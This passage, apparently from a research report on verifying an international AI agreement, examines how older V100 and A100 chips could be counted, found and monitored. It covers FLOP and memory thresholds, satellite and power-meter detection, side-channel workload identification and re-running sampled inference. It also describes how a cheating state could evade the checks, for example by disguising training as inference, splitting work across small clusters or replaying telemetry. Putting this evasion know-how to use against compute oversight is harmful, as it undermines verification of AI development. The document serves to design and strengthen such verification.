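The Commission lets developers estimate FLOP from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. A V100 generating 170 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model achieves only about 2% to 3% of its peak. An inspector who assumed 20%, a plausible figure for training, would get an estimate several times too high.

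Whether a rule counts supporting work on older chips hardly matters for the largest projects. Beam's trainer used up to 1.3 million GB300-hours in reinforcement learning. Even at 5% of peak speed, that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the draft's post-training limit before counting any rollouts. Some other proposals set thresholds too high for the question to arise. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four limit training FLOP. Two of those, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, begin their bans at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times Beam's pretraining.

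Counting rules also apply only to computing that someone reports or discovers. For a hidden stock of V100s, whether the state had to declare the chips matters more than how the rules would count them.

### Which chips count?

The MIRI draft covers older accelerators. Its definition of an AI chip includes any specialized chip designed mainly for AI, regardless of age, and may extend to other hardware that people can repurpose. The broader class of advanced chips includes those made on a 28-nanometer process or a more advanced one. The V100 was made on a 12-nanometer process and the A100 on a 7-nanometer one, so both qualify.

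Parties would have to declare any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, which is about 127 V100s or 51 A100s. Fewer chips would reach a second threshold, based on memory. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or networked to work on the same job. The last condition matters for rollouts and synthetic data because machines can share that work without fast links.

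Scher and colleagues would also count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. This is a sensible precaution for the V100, which many data centers have reason to replace but which still runs. In discussing chip sales, though, Scher and colleagues assume that AI chips typically last only a few years. That may be true of their commercial life, but it is a poor guide to how long a state could use them.

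They reject the argument that old chips will soon be too small a share of the world's computing to matter, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The calculations for a cheating state only partly support this view, because how much a fixed stock of V100s adds to a project depends on the modern chips the state can use alongside it.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less consistent. They set out to cover all AI accelerators except consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which would include V100s and A100s. But their argument that inspectors can keep monitored chips from breaking the rules depends on excluding "legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security". They add that external devices might be able to verify such chips, but leave open whether this would work in every case. Their confidence in monitoring therefore can't be extended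 to older accelerators without further evidence.

Some proposals would use a chip to help verify its own use, which requires built-in security. The chip might, for example, run only approved system software and sign a record of each job. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine this approach alongside external monitoring devices and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They expect that chips without adequate security may need replacing, although operators could fit external devices to existing chips. They also note that locking chips to permitted uses would first require finding the factories and perhaps older clusters. They treat older hardware mainly as a security problem and don't work out what it could contribute to a modern project.

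Their threshold could also come to exclude older chips. They consider computing that thousands of high-end AI chips could do over several months, wherever those chips are, and deliberately avoid tying "high-end" to the leading chips of a particular year. Fifty thousand V100s have the peak speed of about 6,300 H100s, which is clearly within this scope, but of only about 1,600 Rubin chips, which is barely within it. As high-end chips get faster, the same fleet will fall below the threshold even though its output hasn't changed.

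Baker and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a related problem. A state might commit two violations, one with declared chips and one with hidden chips, that are each too small to count but together make a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each part below the overall limit, for instance at half of it. The same reasoning applies when supporting work and the trainer run in separate places, though half may be too high when one part needs far fewer chips than the other.

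Scher and Thiergart start from the chips that states declare and leave the definition of an AI chip to the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists registers of chip locations and several ways of finding hidden facilities for two further proposals, one by Wasil and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues. Neither proposal sets a compute threshold. The comparison has no category for older or insecure chips, so it doesn't show whether any of the eight proposals has separate rules for them.

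Limits on processing speed avoid some of these difficulties because they apply whatever job the chips are doing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Miotti and colleagues would require a license above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (800 V100s), and Aguirre above 10¹⁸ (8,000 V100s). A single cluster of 50,000 V100s would need a license under either proposal but would be too slow to be banned under either. Speed limits still undervalue the V100 at decode, as H100-equivalents do.

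### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must determine what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would let states keep running existing AI services, so inspectors would first have to distinguish inference from training. One way is to restrict the connections between chips, since inference can run with an outside link that is too slow to carry the gradients of a large pretraining run.

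This distinction rests on the assumption that a chip only running a model isn't helping to create a new one. That held well when pretraining dominated, but it fails for reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is inference, so limits on communication affect it less. A rollout's network traffic looks much like that of a long answer from a commercial chatbot. It can show that the chips aren't exchanging gradients, but not what someone will do with the text.

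The same is true of synthetic data and evaluations, which don't need frequent weight updates. A data center could generate training data for a banned model with the same software and at the same speed as it generates reports for customers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and they warn that methods making much better use of inference would threaten the agreement. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about a group of chips, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. That would address the problem, but it would also disrupt the lawful services the agreement is meant to preserve.

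Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, which depends less on the distinction. The operator's declared jobs, including inference, must account for nearly all of the chips' time. The verifier would rerun a sample of the jobs and might also compare the chips' power use with what the jobs should need. The operator would have to declare rollouts like any other use. But many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them, and small violations could disappear in the margin of error. Compute accounting also covers only chips that inspectors know about.

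### The trainer remains

Verifiers don't need to identify every rollout if they can reliably find or rule out a hidden trainer. Rollout chips only generate text, and however many a state has, its model doesn't improve until a trainer computes gradients and updates the weights. That work looks like training under every definition discussed here, and it requires fast links that inspectors can look for.

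The same reply applies to synthetic data, which is useless to the state until it trains a model on the data. For a declared run, the MIRI draft would require the training data to be handed over. If that data included a trillion tokens of rollouts, inspectors could also ask which chips had generated them.

But the trainer uses only part of a project's chips. In Beam's reinforcement learning, it used 18% at the peak, so inspectors who set their threshold by the size of a complete project could overlook it. A state that starts from a published model may also have no main run to find, which strengthens the case for setting the threshold by the trainer's size if inspectors are to watch the trainer.

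## What could verifiers do about older chips?

Including V100s and A100s in an agreement's definitions is easier than the verification work. Verifiers have to count these chips in a way that reflects their usefulness, find undeclared ones, and check what the declared ones are doing.

### Counting by memory

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues originally measured clusters only by speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why they later added memory. The rule now covers clusters with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", which it defines as 1,280 GB of memory. Forty 32 GB V100s or sixteen 80 GB A100s have exactly that much, so one more chip of either kind would bring the cluster under the rule. The smaller versions of both chips have half the memory, so it takes twice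 as many to reach the limit.

The last two columns of the table show the memory bandwidth of the largest cluster that escapes registration, with 16 H100s as 1.

| Chip | Chips needed to pass the speed limit | Chips needed to pass the memory limit | Bandwidth, speed limit only | Bandwidth, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | 127 | 41 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 51 | 17 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
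| H100 | 17 | 17 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rubin | 4 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If only the speed limit applied, an unregistered cluster of older chips could read its memory about twice as fast as 16 H100s, and so generate up to twice as much text. The memory limit prevents this without changing anything for H100s or Rubin chips.

Memory capacity is a better guide than speed to what a cluster can do at inference, because it determines which models fit and how many texts the cluster can generate at once. But it overrates older chips. By memory, an A100 counts as a whole H100 and a V100 as 0.4 of one, although they deliver about 0.6 and 0.15 to 0.25 of an H100's output at long-context decode. Speed underrates them, at 0.32 and 0.13. For a verifier, overrating older chips is the safer mistake. A limit on memory bandwidth would track output more closely, at about 60 V100s or 26 A100s, but bandwidth doesn't show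 whether a large model fits.

MIRI added the memory limit for a different reason, to hinder training spread over many small clusters. Its simulations suggest the limit nearly doubles the cost of such training and forces an evader to use five times as many clusters. Nobody has published a similar estimate for rollouts or synthetic data, which are easier to spread out. By simple division, an evader would need about 400 unregistered clusters for 50,000 V100s under the speed limit alone and 1,250 under both limits.

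The draft's rule on machines that share a job also forbids this, but MIRI concedes that the ban is hard to enforce, because the owner of any one small cluster can deny being part of something larger. The memory limit helps mainly by spreading the work over more sites, which means more technicians who might report what they see. It doesn't keep large models off unregistered hardware, since forty V100s can hold a full 16-bit copy of Beam.

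The draft also counts machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, a test designed with training in mind. That is faster than most home connections but slower than the links inside AI data centers. In the rollout experiments by Li and colleagues, the link between the trainer and the other chips ran at 20 gigabits per second, below that threshold. For supporting work, inspectors would therefore have to rely on the clause about shared jobs.

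The lower limit also covers more lawful owners. Scher and colleagues defend the figure of 16 H100s partly because such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own one. Older chips are cheaper, and at the rental prices Erdil used, 41 V100s cost $17 an hour, about half as much as 17 H100s. Six eight-chip V100 servers or three A100 servers exceed the limit, and many university departments, hospitals and small companies may own that many, often for simulations or image analysis.

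These owners could keep their chips, but the draft would require most small clusters to move to monitored buildings and be used remotely. This would be a minor nuisance for a physics department but a larger one for a hospital that keeps patient data on site. A lighter rule for clusters that exceed only the memory limit, such as registration and occasional inspection, would let many owners keep their clusters on site.

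### Finding chips already sold

Registering new chips at the factory doesn't cover those already sold, so verifiers would still have to search for them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new production goes to monitored sites, the hidden stock can't grow, and verifiers have to search for it only once. They also consider this search the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

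The draft gives states 120 days to locate their clusters and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. States would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks in advance. To check it, Scher and colleagues would obtain sales records for "the previous few years" from chip makers, distributors and server companies. For a chip launched in 2017, the search would have to go back nine years instead. Even then, a record of the first sale doesn't show who owns the chip after two resales.

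Scrapped chips also make hidden chips harder to count. If records show that a country bought 100,000 V100s and its register lists 60,000, some of the missing 40,000 may be in a hidden data center, but owners may have thrown many away years before anyone required a certificate. The difference is therefore only an upper limit on the hidden stock. The unexplained gap should be smaller for A100s, which are newer and more valuable.

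Resales also need attention. Under the draft, parties should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Seven V100s fall below that threshold when measured by speed, so a buyer could acquire that many at a time without reaching it. If the rule measured memory instead, the buyer could acquire only two.

The choice of measure also affects how soon inspectors would look for a large fleet. Scher and colleagues plan to have clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. The appendix with this timetable still uses the old definition based on speed, which counts a single site with 50,000 V100s as 6,300 H100-equivalents, to be monitored by day 10. Measured by memory, the site has 20,000 and would have to be monitored on the first day.

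Public records leave large gaps even for recent chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search based mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements. A data center that has held V100s since 2018 probably produces little new evidence of that kind.

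### What satellites and power meters can see

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can detect at about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW. Their figure comes from a single open-source study by Joshua Clymer, whose program picks out data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller sites than an open-source program can.

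There are physical reasons to expect a limit in that range. A 10 MW site needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a 2,000-square-meter building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A steady 10 MW load is unusual, though some factories and cryptocurrency mines have one, while a 0.1 MW load is like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

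Older chips should be easier to notice because they draw more power for the same amount of computing. The next table gives estimates of how many chips of each type a 10 MW site could hold and how many H100s would provide the same computing. The estimates are based on each chip's maximum power (300 watts for the V100, 400 for the A100 and 700 for the H100) and on the assumption that cooling and other equipment add the same percentage to the power draw of all three.

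| Chip | Chips in a 10 MW site | H100s matched in arithmetic speed | H100s matched in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23,000 | 2,900 | 6,300 |
| A100 | 17,500 | 5,500 | 10,700 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A fleet of V100s used for training would reach 10 MW with less than a third of the computing capacity of an H100 fleet drawing the same power. This higher power draw per unit of computing helps inspectors less if the V100s generate text, and it doesn't help with A100s generating text, because they have slightly more memory bandwidth per watt than H100s. The hypothetical fleet of 50,000 V100s would draw about 21 MW in one place, which satellites could easily detect, but it would be much harder to see if it were divided among many buildings.

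The remaining options are inspections and information from people. In a draft, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for international checks only on clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. They give the same rating to inspections for clusters as small as 100, and to sales records and whistleblower programs for clusters as small as 16. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programs close to ready, since they need no new technology, but warn that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Old chips require more people for the same output because there are more machines to house and repair, so more people may know the secret. Scher and colleagues also suggest monitoring the repair trade and the black market.

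Inspectors who get into a building will recognize a data center at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also need an address, which for a small site usually has to come from records or an informant.

### Watching declared chips

Newer chips may eventually report their own location and activity securely. Scher and colleagues expect this to take two to five more years of development, though they think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years once inspectors have located them. They also suggest bundling location software with essential security updates to encourage owners to install it. Nvidia plans to stop supporting V100 drivers in mid-2028, so bundling would do little for those chips, and they have to be monitored by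 external means.

Verifiers can count chips of any age and watch them with cameras once the chips are in monitored buildings, though cameras can't show what a chip is computing. Under the draft, large data centers could stay where they are, but clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7,900 V100s by speed, would be moved to monitored buildings.

Electrical measurements can reveal more about what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's weights, a step limited by memory bandwidth.

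Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, a detector built without examples of the disguise being tested caught at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, and adding an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

V100s also write new weights when they train, so the method may well transfer, but someone would have to record measurements from V100s first. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks an operator's declarations with similar measurements, also taken from an H200. Monitoring every chip would also cost more, because a fleet of V100s needs eight times as many probes as a fleet of H100s with the same total speed.

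Software can read power use and other activity from the chip itself with almost no overhead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether such readings can reveal hidden training, using 152 workloads that included 59 training jobs disguised as something else. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones. This makes the method a weak check on a hostile state.

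A single power meter for the whole building avoids the cost of probes and the need to trust the operator. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the rhythm that training creates in a building's power use as thousands of chips compute and then exchange gradients about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of measurement still caught at least 87% of the runs. The disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. They have not yet tested the method on a real data center.

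Rollouts are a form of inference, so all of these electrical methods classify them as inference. At a site full of V100s, the methods could confirm that nobody is training models, but training is the less productive use of those chips. The methods are more valuable at sites with modern hardware, where they could detect the chips doing the training.

### Telling rollouts from ordinary inference

Unlike chips in a commercial service, rollout chips need new weights all the time. Verifiers could exploit this if limits on outside connections also applied to incoming data. At the speed estimated earlier, 128 A100s (the number of chips in an example by Scher and Thiergart) writing long solutions with an 8-billion-weight model produce about 320 kilobytes of text per second. Over a link that can carry no more than that, a new 16 GB copy of the weights would take 14 hours to arrive. Sending only the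 5% of weights that change would take about 40 minutes.

Such delays would leave the rollouts badly out of date, but they would occur only if the limit is close to the site's real text traffic. If the limit were ten times higher, the changed weights would arrive in about four minutes. Synthetic data generation would continue in either case, because its model stays the same for weeks.

Re-running a random sample of the declared jobs could also detect changing weights. Such checks used to give only approximate matches, because different chips round numbers differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips. In tests with a 4-billion-weight model, the program reproduced the chips' results exactly.

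The verifier has to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model, the software versions and the number of texts in each batch. The weights matter most for rollouts, because the model changes every few minutes. If an operator may run only models on an approved list, the changing model will not match any of them, whatever the text is about. Text from an approved model would still pass the check, even if a state meant to use it as training data.

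The number of samples depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch, not on how many chips there are. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1%, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of detection. Cankaya estimates that re-running them for a large model would occupy about three server processors for a day if the texts are of typical length, and at least ten times as many if the re-runs must also imitate the rounding. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so a fleet of 50,000 V100s needs no more re-running than a much smaller modern fleet.

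The program has no profile for the V100 yet. Until somebody writes one, verifiers could repeat the work on their own V100s. The program also covers only inference, and it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models like Beam. Cankaya found that these models give repeatable results, however, and expects the method to extend to them.

Re-running is useful only if the operator's records are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records all traffic into and out of a cluster. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft also by Cankaya, makes the gateway part of a larger system for existing chips. The verifier would receive only coded fingerprints of the traffic, but could later demand the data behind a random sample of them. Machines inside the data center would examine that data.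 Cankaya thinks the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That will be harder with V100s because they are worth so little.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Older chips in the tests | Can it tell rollouts from ordinary inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and cameras | Ready to use | Works on any chip | No |
| Current probe on each chip | Measurements on one H200 | None | No |
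| Power meter for the building | Simulation | None | No |
| Recording network traffic | Design | None | Probably, from deliveries of new weights |
| Re-running sampled inference | Exact matches on four kinds of chip | A100 | Yes, if operators must declare the weights |

None of these measures requires security features on the chip, but they all depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A reader of the working draft objected that a state could build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important but outside the system's scope.

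### Buying and destroying old chips

Only destroying the chips removes the need for further monitoring. Under the draft, governments could buy chips outright or offer owners benefits such as cheap electricity for moving them to a monitored site. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. Nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. Under it, states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

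A government could offer V100 owners free time on monitored H100s in exchange for their old chips, for less than those chips would cost to rent. At Erdil's rental prices, eight V100s cost $3.36 an hour, while one H100, which matches their combined peak speed, costs $2.10. Owners who mainly run language models might need two H100s to keep the same output, which would cost $4.20 an hour. The case for an exchange is weaker for A100s, because three of them have about the speed of one H100 but nearly twice its memory bandwidth, and many owners still depend on them.

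Verifiers could buy up older chips. A state that is hiding chips will not sell them, but buying the rest would reduce the supply of second-hand chips and the number of small clusters that inspectors have to visit, so unexplained clusters would stand out more. Verifiers should keep a few hundred V100s to re-run declared work.

### Which chips to look for first

In the middle case of the earlier model of a cheating state's gains, a V100 does a fifth of an H100's supporting work, and four fifths of the project can move to older chips. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s and 50,000 V100s would lose one H100's worth of output for each H100 that inspectors find, and a fifth as much for each V100. By this rough estimate, searching for V100s makes sense only if finding one takes less than a fifth of the effort of finding an H100.

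The contrast is greater if the state has only 2,000 H100s. It then has more V100s than it can use, so losing the first 10,000 would make no difference. But each H100 it loses reduces output by the equivalent of five H100s, because the trainer can no longer keep up with the rollouts. The best response is therefore to look for the state's few modern chips, even though old chips help such a state the most.

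Those modern chips may be harder to find than the V100s. Two thousand H100s draw about 2 MW, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect, while the V100s would draw ten times as much if the state kept them together. Inspectors who find a large group of V100s should therefore ask where its weights come from and where its text goes, because if the group is generating rollouts, both are exchanged with the chips doing the training.

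Where a state has many declared modern chips running lawful services, verifiers should first learn to tell those services from rollouts. Once those chips are under reliable control, a dedicated search for uncounted older chips becomes worthwhile. It should start with A100s, which do more work per chip and can run larger models than the others.

Sales records are an exception to this order because they get harder to collect as companies close, staff leave and chips change hands. Governments could ask manufacturers and server companies to preserve their V100 and A100 records now, at little cost and without waiting for an agreement.
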